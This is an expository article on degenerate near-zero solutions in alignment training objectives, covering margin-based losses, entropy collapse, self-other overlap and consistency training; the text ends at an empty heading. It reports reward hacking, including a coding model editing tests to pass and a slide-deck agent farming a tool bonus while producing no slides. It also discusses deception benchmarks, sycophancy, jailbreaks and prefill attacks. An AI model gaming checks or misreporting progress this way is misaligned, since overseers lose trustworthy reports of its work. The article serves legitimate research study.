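# Degenerate near-zero solutions in alignment training objectives

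## What a collapsed solution is

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to improve the value of a formula called the training objective. The formula stands in for what the developers want. A spam filter's objective, for example, might count the emails that the filter misclassifies. Some objectives have a *collapsed solution*, a state in which the objective takes a good value, or training stops, because a quantity that should carry information is near zero or constant. For example, a network that gives every text the score 0 is perfectly consistent, but its scores carry no information about any text. Collapsed solutions are also commonly called "degenerate solutions" or "trivial solutions".

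The problem matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because many alignment methods depend on differences between outputs. A good answer must score differently from a bad one, and the output of a false-statement detector must vary with the statement.

### Policies, rewards and other terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a number, the *reward*, for how well each of its attempts went. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the setup with a thermostat. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and its *policy* is the rule for switching the heater on or off at each temperature. A language model's policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input. Asked for the capital of France,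 it might assign a probability of 0.97 to "Paris" and spread the rest over other answers.

No simple formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, on human comparisons or demonstrations until it can score any answer. If it scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the alternative 1.5, the *margin* between them is 0.5. Some loss functions require a margin of a set size and others do not. A *critic* predicts the expected final reward from a partly finished output, such as the first half of a proof. The *advantage* is how much better an output did than expected. If a proof receives a reward of 1 and the critic predicted 0.7, the advantage is 0.3. The advantage sets the size and direction of the policy update, so an advantage of zero produces no update from the reward.

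Training on reward alone can move a policy far from the competent model it started as. The usual restraint is a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a fixed reference model. Lambert writes the combined goal as maximizing the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37.

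*Entropy*, H = −Σ p log p summed over the possible outputs, measures how spread out a policy's output probabilities are. Two equally likely outputs give 0.69, a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.06, and certainty gives 0. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. For example, a probe might use those numbers to classify a statement as true or false.

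Collapse can occur in many parts of alignment training. It occurs in objectives that pull a network's internal representations together, in rewards that vary too little to train on, and in preference training that lowers the probability of the good answer along with the bad one. Probes can shrink their weights or activations, as can feature dictionaries, which split activations into separate features. Critics can give nearly constant output, and policies trained on checkable rewards can lose entropy. Rewards for a model's confidence or agreement with itself also have collapsed solutions.

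### Two scores that should agree

Suppose a scorer looks at two features of an answer, quality and length, and multiplies each by a weight. Answer x has quality 2 and length 1; answer y has quality 2 and length 3. They are equally good, so their scores a = w·x and b = w·y ought to match, and training minimizes (a − b)². Written out:

a = 2w₁ + w₂, b = 2w₁ + 3w₂, (a − b)² = 4w₂²

Setting both weights to zero makes both scores and the loss zero, which is the lowest value a square can take. This scorer is useless because it gives every answer a 0. The weights (1, 0), which score by quality and ignore length, also reach a loss of zero, so the objective does not favour the useful scorer over the useless one.

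We now add a third answer z, with quality 1 and length 1, which people have judged worse than x. Its score is c = w·z, and we require a to exceed c by at least 1. Since a − c = w₁, this means w₁ ≥ 1. The zero solution fails this requirement, while the weights (1, 0) satisfy it and still have an agreement loss of zero. A softer version adds the penalty max(0, 1 − (a − c)) to the loss, with the results below.

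| Weights (w₁, w₂) | a | b | c | Agreement loss | Gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.001, 0) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The choice of 1 is arbitrary, since any positive gap would exclude the zero solution. A gap of zero would not, because all-zero weights satisfy a ≥ c. The gap must also be between two values that ought to differ. Requiring a gap of 1 between a and b would also exclude w = 0, but the agreement loss could then never fall below 1.

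Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, described the same difficulty for networks that map images to points. They wrote that minimizing the distance between similar images will usually lead to a collapsed solution, since a network with constant output makes every distance zero. To prevent this, they added a second term that pushes dissimilar images apart until they are a distance m from each other. An older formulation, restated in *Distance Metric Learning vs Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2008), makes similar points close while requiring the distances between dissimilar points to add up to at least 1. If the constraint uses squared distances instead, it still excludes zero, but the best solution always measures differences along a single direction and ignores all the others.

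Ordinary prediction does not have this weakness. If b were a human rating fixed at 2, the loss at w = 0 would be (0 − 2)² = 4. The toy case can collapse because both sides of the comparison depend on the same weights. Dawid and LeCun (2023) draw this contrast for full-sized networks in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*. Plain regression does not collapse, but two encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of numbers, its embedding) trained only to agree are likely to ignore their inputs and output identical constants.

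### Three questions about any collapse

A collapsed state can be an optimum of the objective, one of several tied optima, or not an optimum at all. The toy case shows the first two, depending on the features. Without the quality feature, the scorer has only length to go on, and the loss becomes 4w², whose only minimum is w = 0. This is *collapse at the optimum*, where the collapsed solution is a best solution of the objective as written and useful solutions score no better. With both features present, useful and useless weights score exactly the same. This narrower case is *collapse among ties*, where noise or drift in training leads to the collapsed solution.

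The remaining possibility is *collapse in training*, where optimization moves toward the collapsed state or gets stuck there even though better solutions exist. *Re-JEPA* (2026) gives an example with two weights. The input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the correct output is the same number, and the network multiplies the input by θ and then by w. With half the squared error as the loss, the expected loss is ½(wθ − 1)². It is 0 at w = θ = 1 and ½ at w = θ = 0, so the collapsed point is worse. But the gradient, the slope that training follows downhill, is θ(wθ − 1) with respect to w and w(wθ − 1) with respect to θ. Both are zero at w = θ = 0, so training that starts exactly there stays there.

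A low loss does not show whether a solution has collapsed. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that for one common agreement loss, the negative cosine between predicted and actual embeddings, a constant nonzero embedding reaches the lowest possible value, even though its variation between inputs is zero. Under a different loss, a constant solution may not be optimal. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares two ways of training an encoder to anticipate the next state of an environment. If the loss measures only prediction error, a constant encoder is the global minimum. If the network must instead pick the true next state out of B candidates, a constant encoder has a loss of log B, which is the loss from blind guessing. In that case, if some encoder places the true state closer than the average candidate, there are encoders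 arbitrarily close to the constant one that have a lower loss.

In the length-only version of the toy case, gradient descent moves training toward the collapsed solution. The slope of 4w² is 8w, so with a step size of 0.1, each update reduces the weight to a fifth of its previous value. After five updates, a weight of 1 has shrunk to about 0.0003. With both features, the same updates shrink w₂ in the same way but leave w₁ unchanged, so the outcome depends on the initial value of w₁.

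Weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, can break such a tie even when the penalty is small. It adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, which makes zero the unique minimum. At λ = 0.01 and the same step size, each update multiplies w₁ by 0.998, so only about 13 percent of w₁ remains after 1,000 updates. In the example from *Re-JEPA*, by contrast, nothing pulls the weights toward zero along the line w = θ. Training escapes slowly because the slope near zero is small, about 0.01 in size for each weight when both equal 0.01.

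A change to the training method can affect whether a network collapses without changing which solutions are optimal. Many agreement methods use a stop-gradient, which treats one side of the comparison as fixed during each update. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* notes that the stop-gradient doesn't change the objective's value for any solution, including the constant one, but can move a network that starts out non-constant away from collapse.

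**A near-zero solution may have lost information or only scale.** The weights (0.001, 0) in the table produce tiny scores in the right order, and multiplying them by 1,000 restores the useful scorer exactly, but no multiplication can restore it from (0, 0). Effective rank is one measure that captures this difference for embeddings. It is roughly the number of independent directions over which the embeddings spread, and *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses it because rescaling all embeddings by a constant leaves it unchanged. Information loss can also be partial. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) distinguishes full collapse, in which the embeddings do not vary at all, from dimensional collapse, in which they still vary, but only along some directions.

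A more direct test is to train a probe on the embeddings and see what it can recover. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* for networks trained on small images from ten classes. With a well-chosen weight on the term that keeps embeddings spread out, a probe classified 90.9 percent of images correctly. With a weight a hundred times smaller, accuracy fell to 27.2 percent.

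Shrinking the rewards can still do damage when another term in the objective keeps a fixed size. If every reward shrinks a thousandfold and the KL coefficient β stays fixed, the effect on the policy is the same as making the KL penalty a thousand times stronger. Restoring the scale automatically can make a small difference in reward count as much as a large one. *Learning to Present* (2026), an experiment in training a language model to build slide decks, compared outputs in pairs and normalized the rewards within each pair, so the advantages were +1 and −1 whether the two rewards were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.501 and 0.500.

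### When a small value is healthy

A small number is not always a fault. A policy that has found the one right answer should have low entropy. If the question is "what is 7 × 8?", a policy should put most of its probability on 56. But a policy that puts 0.99 on 54 can have exactly the same entropy as one that puts 0.99 on 56, so entropy alone does not distinguish success from failure. Low entropy is more worrying when many good outputs exist, as with a policy that answers every request for a poem with the same sonnet.

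Some of the entropy loss in reinforcement learning is healthy. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) split the training data by size of reward and trained on each part. The entropy of the first generated token (a word or piece of a word) was substantially lower in the high-reward group, which suggests that the overall fall in entropy came mainly from growing confidence where the reward was high. This measurement covers only the first token, so it doesn't show what happens later in an answer.

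A workable test therefore needs a second quantity. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trained an agent to carry out long research tasks, declared a collapse only when entropy dropped by a set amount while the average outcome score stayed flat over several checks in a row. In its words, "policy convergence and entropy collapse are not the same event." This rule still depends on thresholds that someone has to choose, and a flat score may mean the policy is already as good as it can get.

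Higher entropy is not always safer, either. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, studied runs in which the reward fell by more than half and stayed down. Entropy rose sharply as the reward fell. They also call this collapse, though it differs from a policy narrowing to one output. In one setting, the untreated run failed at roughly 500 steps. Training stayed stable when the researchers blocked the strongest entropy-raising updates, but failed at about 250 steps when they also blocked the strongest entropy-lowering ones.

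Inspecting outputs one at a time will not reveal a narrowed policy either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output may score highly, and that the damage appears only in the diversity of many outputs and the range of tasks they cover.

### Collapse and reward exploitation

Reward hacking produces training curves similar to those of a collapse, but it is a different fault. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) defines it as an agent getting its reward from weak points in how its work is evaluated, and not from doing the task it was given. The standard example is a coding model that edits the tests so that they pass. The reward may still vary a great deal and provide a strong training signal, but that signal reinforces the wrong behaviour, whereas in a collapse the signal itself, or the variety of behaviour it acts on, has dwindled. The two faults therefore need different remedies.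 Requiring a gap between two scores, for example, does not stop a model from editing tests. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook of failed training runs, covers collapse failures and reward-driven failures in separate chapters.

The two can nevertheless occur together. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that converge on whatever template earns the most reward, regardless of the input. The slide-deck experiment in *Learning to Present* shows the combination in more detail. After 200 training steps, the model finished 95.8 percent of its test assignments, with an average quality of 0.724 out of 1. By step 1,000, it used all 35 of its turns to call a tool that reviews the deck, and it made no slides. The tool reported success whatever state the deck was in, and each success earned 0.01, for a total of 0.35. Meanwhile, average training reward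 rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1, which looked like steady progress.

The flawed bonus rewarded the empty action, and the policy then narrowed to that action alone. *Learning to Present* attributes the collapse to the bonus, the lack of a KL penalty, and the comparison of only two outputs at a time.

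## Loss functions that require a gap and loss functions that do not

Requiring a good answer to outscore a worse one by at least 1 kept the two-feature scorer from collapsing. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the most general account of when a requirement like this works. Its framework covers any model that chooses among possible answers by comparing their scores, and it sorts common loss functions by the gap each one enforces.

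The score is an *energy*, written E(W, Y, X), where X is the input, Y is a possible answer and W is the model's weights. A low energy means the answer fits the input, and the model outputs the answer with the lowest energy. If an image classifier assigns a photo of a truck energies of 0.2 for "truck", 1.5 for "car" and 3.0 for "animal", it answers "truck". Reward models use the opposite sign, so a reward is in effect a negative energy.

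Energies have no fixed unit. Adding 10 to all three energies would leave the answer unchanged, because only the comparison matters. If all the energies are equal, the model's choice carries no information about the photo. LeCun and colleagues call this a flat energy surface, and they call the solution collapsed when the surface is zero everywhere.

Training changes the weights to minimize the loss, which is separate from the energy that the model minimizes when it picks an answer. Most of the losses below depend on just two energies. The energy of the correct answer is e₁, and e₂ is the energy of the "most offending incorrect answer", the tutorial's term for the wrong answer with the lowest energy. For the truck photo, e₁ is 0.2 and e₂ is 1.5. When answers are continuous, such as real numbers, an answer counts as wrong if it lies more than a set distance from the correct one.

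### Learning the square of a number

To show how a loss and a network can fail together, LeCun and colleagues trained small models to compute Y = X². They drew 200 values of X at random between −1 and 1 and paired each with its square. They began with the *energy loss*, e₁, which only lowers the energy of the correct answer.

Their first model was an ordinary regression network with one input, 20 hidden units and one output, G(X). Its energy was |G(X) − Y|, the distance between the network's output and the proposed answer. For a given X, the graph of this energy against Y is a V with its tip at Y = G(X). Training can move the tip but not change the slopes, so when the tip is at X², every other answer has a higher energy. The energy surface took the right shape after a few passes through the data.

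The second model sent X through one network and Y through another, each with 10 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its energy was the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of outputs. This design helps when an input has several right answers. For example, "the cat ate the" can continue with "mouse" or "bird", and a robot may be able to pass an obstacle on either side. With two trainable networks, the energy can be low for several answers, while a V-shaped energy has only one lowest point. This flexibility also creates a risk of collapse, and Dawid and LeCun conclude that every model able to make several predictions for one input is susceptible to it.

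The second model collapsed when trained with the energy loss, as encoders trained only to produce matching outputs tend to do. Its energy surface was nearly flat by the ninth epoch.

Training moves toward collapse because shrinking the outputs lowers the loss. Suppose the two networks have learned the task fairly well, and their outputs for correct pairs differ by 0.1 in total. Halving every output of both networks halves the loss to 0.05, and halving again gives 0.025, although the model still picks the same answers. A perfect solution, with the first network computing X² and the second copying Y, would have a loss of zero, the same as the flat surface produced when every output is zero. But networks this small can only approximate a square, so some error always remains, and shrinking the outputs always reduces it. The flat surface is therefore the optimum for these networks.

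LeCun and colleagues then kept the second model and changed the loss. The *square-square loss* is

e₁² + max(0, m − e₂)²

where m is a positive margin. The second part is a *contrastive term*, which raises the loss when a wrong answer has an energy below m. With this loss, the surface had the right shape by the 34th pass. The tutorial prints a minus sign between the two parts in some places, which must be a slip, since it would reward low energies for wrong answers.

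The *negative log-likelihood loss* also worked. It turns energies into probabilities and penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. This raises the energies of all the answers, most strongly those that the model considers likely. The surface had the right shape by the 11th pass, but each update needed more computation. The researchers approximated the sum over all possible answers with 20 evenly spaced values of Y, so they had to compute slopes at 20 points, compared with two for the square-square loss. However, the square-square loss requires first searching for the most offending wrong answer.

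### The sufficient condition

A model answers correctly when e₁ < e₂. The stricter condition e₁ + m < e₂, for some positive margin m, makes the answer robust. LeCun and colleagues looked for a property of the loss that would guarantee this result.

Their condition uses a map of all the pairs (e₁, e₂) that the model can produce with some choice of weights. The line e₁ + m = e₂ divides the map into a good side, where the gap is larger than m, and a bad side, where it is not. Minimizing the loss gives the desired gap if at least one reachable point on the good side has a lower loss than every reachable point on the bad side. In symbols, with Q for the loss as a function of the two energies, there must be a reachable pair (e₁, e₂) with e₁ + m < e₂ such that

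Q(e₁, e₂) < Q(e₁′, e₂′) for every reachable pair with e₁′ + m ≥ e₂′

The energies of any other answers stay fixed in this comparison. A flat surface has e₁′ = e₂′, so it is on the bad side for every positive m. A flat surface therefore cannot be a minimum of a loss that meets the condition with a positive margin.

The table gives the tutorial's margins for six losses, along with the value of each loss when every answer has the same energy c.

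| Loss | Formula | Margin | Value on a flat surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | e₁ | none | c |
| Perceptron | e₁ − lowest energy of any answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, m + e₁ − e₂) | m | m |
| Square-square | e₁² + max(0, m − e₂)² | m | at least m²/2 |
| Log | log(1 + exp(e₁ − e₂)) | any positive value | log 2, about 0.69 |
| Negative log-likelihood | e₁ + (1/β) log Σ exp(−βE) | any positive value | (1/β) log K for K answers |

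In the last row, the sum runs over all the answers and β is a positive constant.

If every energy on a surface is 0, the energy loss is 0, which is its minimum when energies cannot be negative. The perceptron loss is 0 − 0 = 0, also its minimum. With m set to 1, the hinge loss is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, whereas it is 0 on any surface with a gap of 1 or more. Of the three losses, only the hinge loss is higher on the flat surface than on a useful one.

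If the flat surface sits at a height of 5 instead, the energy loss is 5, and training will lower the whole surface without tilting it. The perceptron loss is still 0 and the hinge loss is still 1.

A margin of 0 slightly overstates what the perceptron loss guarantees. The condition requires the loss to be strictly lower when the correct answer has the lowest energy, but the perceptron loss is 0 both in that case and in a tie. It rises above 0 only when some wrong answer has lower energy than the correct one.

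The hinge loss depends only on the difference between the energies of the correct and incorrect answers, so it is the same for energies of 2 and 3 as for 0 and 1. The square-square loss also pushes the correct answer's energy toward zero, so it is 4 for the first pair and 0 for the second. It is therefore suitable only for energies that cannot fall below zero, such as distances.

The log loss has no margin to set. It falls from 0.69 at a tie to 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap by smaller and smaller amounts. This can make the gap too large. Dawid and LeCun object that the negative log-likelihood loss favours an infinitely large difference between the energy of the training data and the energy of points right next to it. They recommend limiting the weights or adding another regularizer.

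### Architectures that cannot go flat

The entry "none" for the energy loss applies to models in general, but the right architecture can make up for the lack of a contrastive term. The regression network in the squaring experiment is one example, and the tutorial gives a second for classification. In the second example, each class has a fixed centre, and the energy of a class is the squared distance from the network's output to that centre.

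Suppose the centres of two classes lie at 0 and 2 on a line, and the network outputs a number g. The energies of the two classes are g² and (g − 2)². Their sum is smallest at g = 1, where both are 1, so they can't both be zero. Minimizing the energy loss on an example of the first class moves g to 0, where the gap between the energies is 4. LeCun and Huang (2005) explain in *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models* that pulling the output toward one centre pushes it away from the others.

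The protection disappears if training can also move the centres. They can then merge, and a network that always outputs the merged point has zero energy for every class and every input. A contrastive term prevents this. LeCun and Huang used one to train a network, together with adjustable models of each class, to recognize five kinds of toy from many angles. Its error rate on new toys was 6.3 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for a standard network trained with squared error. The contrastive loss therefore works on a real task, but the two systems also differed in design, so the improvement may not come from the loss.

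### Permitting collapse and driving toward it

The perceptron loss permits a flat surface, yet it has often worked well. LeCun and colleagues give two reasons why a zero margin does not always lead to collapse: collapsed solutions occupy a small part of the space of possible weights, and "nothing drives the system toward them". In slides with the same title as the tutorial, LeCun, Chopra and colleagues write that the loss "works pretty well in practice", particularly when the model cannot represent a flat surface.

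The evidence for this is mostly working systems from the 1990s and early 2000s. The tutorial reports excellent results for a recognizer of isolated spoken words trained with another zero-margin loss, but it calls the missing margin the main problem with the perceptron loss. It adds that this problem is not fatal when the energy is linear in the weights, although in theory the lack of a margin may make a model less stable. LeCun and Huang had credited the perceptron loss with training a better-known system, a commercial handwriting recognizer. That credit is doubtful because, according to the later tutorial, the bank-check reader that went into commercial use was trained with the negative log-likelihood loss.

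In the two-network model, the energy loss pushes the outputs to shrink as long as any error remains. With the perceptron loss, the gradient is zero once the model ranks all the training answers correctly, so the weights stop changing. But this depends on two assumptions that often fail.

One is that no other term in the objective favours small weights. Consider a model with a single weight w, where the gap e₂ − e₁ equals w. With weight decay, the perceptron objective is max(0, −w) + λw², and its only minimum is at w = 0, as in the two-feature scorer. The hinge objective with a margin of 1 is max(0, 1 − w) + λw², and its minimum is at w = 1 for any λ up to 0.5. A larger λ reduces the gap, to 0.1 at λ = 5, but never to zero. In the perceptron case, weight decay alone only shrinks the gap, and the correct answer keeps the lower energy as long as w is positive.

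The second assumption is that the training examples agree with each other. Suppose three people compare answers A and B to the same question, and two prefer A while one prefers B. Let g be the energy of B minus the energy of A, so that a positive g means the model favours A. Adding up the three perceptron losses gives

2 max(0, −g) + max(0, g)

For this question, the perceptron loss is 1 at g = 1, 2 at g = −1 and 0 at g = 0. Minimizing it drives the model toward a tie, so the model loses the majority's preference.

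The hinge loss with a margin of 1 is 2 max(0, 1 − g) + max(0, 1 + g), which equals 3 at a tie and reaches its minimum of 2 at g = 1. The log loss is lowest at g = log 2, or about 0.69, where A's odds are two to one, matching the votes. Both losses keep the majority's preference. People often disagree like this when comparing model outputs, which is one reason to prefer losses with a positive margin when training reward models. The tutorial's condition does not determine the outcome in such cases, because it applies to one training example at a time and assumes that some choice of weights gives that example the required gap.

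### Where training stops

LeCun and colleagues stress that their condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loss may fail it and still produce a good model. The condition also concerns only the minima of the loss, and gradient descent can stall before it reaches one.

LeCun and Huang had included a condition on the updates themselves. At points where the gap is exactly m, a small step that lowers the loss must also widen the gap. In symbols,

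(∂e₁/∂W − ∂e₂/∂W) · ∂L/∂W > 0

This covers the direction in which training moves at the boundary between good and bad solutions, but guarantees nothing far from the boundary on the bad side, where the surface may be so flat that changing the weights barely changes the energies.

Work on recognizing people across photographs shows how much this can matter. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, trained networks on sets of three photos: an anchor, a second photo of the same person and a photo of someone else. The *triplet loss* is a hinge loss on distances between the network's outputs,

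max(0, m + D(anchor, same) − D(anchor, other))

A network that gives every photo the same output has a loss equal to the margin m, while a good network has a loss of 0, so collapse does not minimize the loss. Even so, training often went wrong when the researchers used a separate step to search the dataset for hard triplets, such as those containing different people who look alike.

With that method, mean average precision, a retrieval score out of 100, was 61.4 at a margin of 0.2 but only 16.6 at 0.1 and 32.0 at 0.5. The researchers report that the two lower-scoring runs got stuck in a bad local optimum. When they instead chose the hardest examples within each small random batch, the scores were between 63.8 and 65.3 for all four margins from 0.1 to 1.0. The loss was still a hinge on the same distances, so the improvement came from the choice of examples. Replacing the hinge with the log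 loss gave the best score, 65.8. These figures come from a single validation set, and a low score does not by itself prove that the outputs had become constant.

Hermans and colleagues also noticed that training collapsed more easily with squared distances than with plain ones, although they did not compare the two side by side. The slope of each distance, which determines how strongly training moves the outputs, may explain the difference. The slope of a squared distance is twice the distance, so it is only 0.02 when two outputs are 0.01 apart. At zero distance the slope is also zero, which gives squared distances the same kind of stalling point as the two-weight network in *Re-JEPA*. A plain distance has a slope of 1 however close the outputs are, except at exactly zero, where the slope is undefined.

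Forcing all outputs to have length 1 does not reliably prevent collapse. Hermans and colleagues avoided this normalization in their final experiments partly because it can hide a slow collapse. *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful* (2020) points out that if the gradient calculation ignores the normalization, rescaling the outputs to length 1 undoes much of each update, especially for outputs that are close together. The paper identifies the triplets for which standard gradient descent leads to bad local minima and proposes a small change to the loss that avoids them.

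Batch size may matter too. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) proposes that training on the hardest wrong examples leads to collapse when a batch contains far more examples than the output has dimensions. As evidence, it cites Hermans and colleagues, who succeeded with 72 photos per batch and 128 dimensions, and an earlier experiment that failed with thousands of photos per batch and the same number of dimensions. This is weak evidence for a general rule because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

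## Objectives that pull internal representations together

The triplet loss includes a photo of someone else, which the network must keep at a distance. Several alignment methods leave out that third item and only train a model to make two internal states alike. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, give the general form of such an objective:

E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

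Here x is an input, τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it, f is the part of the network that should stay the same, and d measures disagreement.

A constant f gives a loss of zero, as with the encoders trained only to agree. Other measures of disagreement have the same problem, because any sensible measure is zero for identical items and never negative. The constant solution requires only that the network can produce a constant and that training can change both sides of the comparison.

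### Self-other overlap

Self-other overlap fine-tuning is meant to make language models less deceptive by training them to have similar activations for statements about themselves and about others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) draw the idea from neuroscience, where studies link empathy with overlapping neural responses to oneself and to others.

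Each training example is a pair of prompts. One tells the model that it plans to steal an item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other puts a burglar called Bob in the model's place. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two prompts' activations at the output of one attention layer.

In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal the more expensive of two items, and only the model knows which room holds it. Sending Bob to the room with the cheaper item counts as deception. The table also gives scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversation quality scored out of 10.

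| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After fine-tuning | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26 | 7.30 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81 | 8.40 |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96 | 8.50 |

The effect did not always carry over to new scenarios. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob entirely, but Mistral-7B still deceived him 99.7 percent of the time.

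Suppose one activation equals a × item + b × person, where item is +1 for a vase and −1 for a coin, and person is +1 for the model and −1 for Bob. The prompts in a pair share the item, so their activations differ by 2b and the squared loss is 4b². The loss is zero when b = 0, and the activation then doesn't distinguish the model from Bob. The value of a doesn't affect the loss, so the activation could still distinguish the vase from the coin (a = 1) or be constant (a = 0).

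Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could erase useful distinctions between self and other, and they tested for this with a scenario in which the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places. The model had to identify where Bob believed the object was. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent in the two smaller models and fell to 95.2 percent in the largest. The distinction probably survived in part because training stopped far from the optimum. In Mistral-7B, the squared difference between self and other activations, averaged over the network's layers, fell only from 0.107 to 0.078.

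These additional tests matter because a collapsed model could still have a low deception rate. The printed test template always puts the cheap item in the first room, so a model that always answered with the second room would count as completely honest.

As a safeguard, Carauleanu and colleagues propose a *capability term*. They used it only in a separate experiment with small simulated agents, in which one agent earned a reward for luring another to the wrong landmark. The loss was

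MSE(A_self, A_other) + MSE(v_current, v_baseline)

where MSE is the mean squared error, A stands for activations, v is the agent's velocity, and the baseline is the agent before fine-tuning. If the baseline moves at +1 in one situation and −1 in another, an agent with constant activations can do no better than a velocity of 0 in both, which costs 1. The constant network therefore no longer has a perfect score.

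Carauleanu and colleagues compare this term to the KL penalty. Both preserve the baseline's faults, and here the baseline was the deceptive agent. Even so, the fine-tuned agent behaved more like an honest agent than like the deceptive one. The researchers expect larger experiments on language models to include such a term.

### Matching a fixed copy of the model

*Consistency training* teaches a model to treat a prompt with a misleading addition (the wrapped prompt) like the same prompt without it (the clean prompt). The addition might be a user's wrong opinion, which tempts models to agree, a fault known as sycophancy. It might also be a jailbreak, text designed to get around the model's refusals. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a version that works on activations. Its loss is the average, over layers and tokens,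 of

‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h comes from the model in training and h₀ from the same model before training.

Because the target h₀ is fixed, the objective is ordinary prediction, and a model that produces the same activations for every input can no longer reach zero loss. Its lowest possible loss is the variance of the clean activations, whereas a model that ignores the misleading additions has a loss of 0.

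Before training, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They copied activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. Copying at a single layer gave only 65 percent. During training, matching every token position led to divergent behaviour, so they matched only the tokens shared at the end of both prompts. The method reduced sycophancy about as well as training the model to give the same written answer to both prompts, but it was less effective against jailbreaks.

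Protection against collapse depends on where the target comes from. In the version described in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the model processes the clean prompt again at every step, with a stop-gradient on the result. If that pass uses the current weights, the target changes during training, and a model that produced the same representations for every prompt would have zero loss.

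Gautam and colleagues kept the original model as the target, but methods that match activations still failed in two of their settings. One was the prefill attack, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Yes, absolutely". The researchers call the activation losses degenerate here because they contributed almost nothing to training. This is probably because a language model's activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The request comes before the attacker's words, so its activations are the same with or without them, and there is no difference for the loss to reduce.

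In the other setting, a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers, which leads some models to write as if distressed. All three activation methods raised the rate of highly distressed answers above the original model's, while training on written answers brought the rate close to zero.

### Variance floors and covariance terms

Without a fixed target, training can penalize a lack of variation directly. VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and Yann LeCun published in 2022, adds a *variance floor* to the matching loss. For each dimension of the embedding, the penalty is

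max(0, γ − √(Var + ε))

The calculation starts with the variance of that dimension across a batch of inputs. Adding a tiny constant ε and taking the square root gives roughly the standard deviation. If this is below the target γ, the penalty is the shortfall; otherwise it is zero. The loss averages these penalties over all dimensions. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, four inputs give the following results.

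| Values of one dimension | Variance | √(Var + ε) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 9 | 3.00 | 0 |

The square root matters when the embeddings are close to collapse. If the values are ±δ, the push on each one is proportional to δ/√(δ² + ε). At δ = 0.1 this is 0.995, close to its maximum of 1, whereas a floor on the variance itself would give 2δ, or 0.2. The constant ε keeps the slope finite, but it also weakens the push once δ falls below about 0.01. If the outputs are exactly constant, the push is zero, so a fully collapsed network would stay collapsed.

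A minimum variance for each dimension does not prevent dimensions from duplicating each other. The embeddings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a variance of 1 in both dimensions, but the second dimension always equals the first. VICReg therefore also penalizes the squared covariance between dimensions, which is 1 for these two embeddings and 0 for embeddings spread evenly over (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Lee (2026) notes in *Vision-Predictor-Action* that the penalty detects only linear relationships, so one dimension could still be the square of another.

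Effective rank measures this kind of partial collapse. If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along the i-th principal direction, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Two directions with equal shares give 2, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4, and a single direction gives 1.

### Contrastive examples, Gaussian matching and stop-gradients

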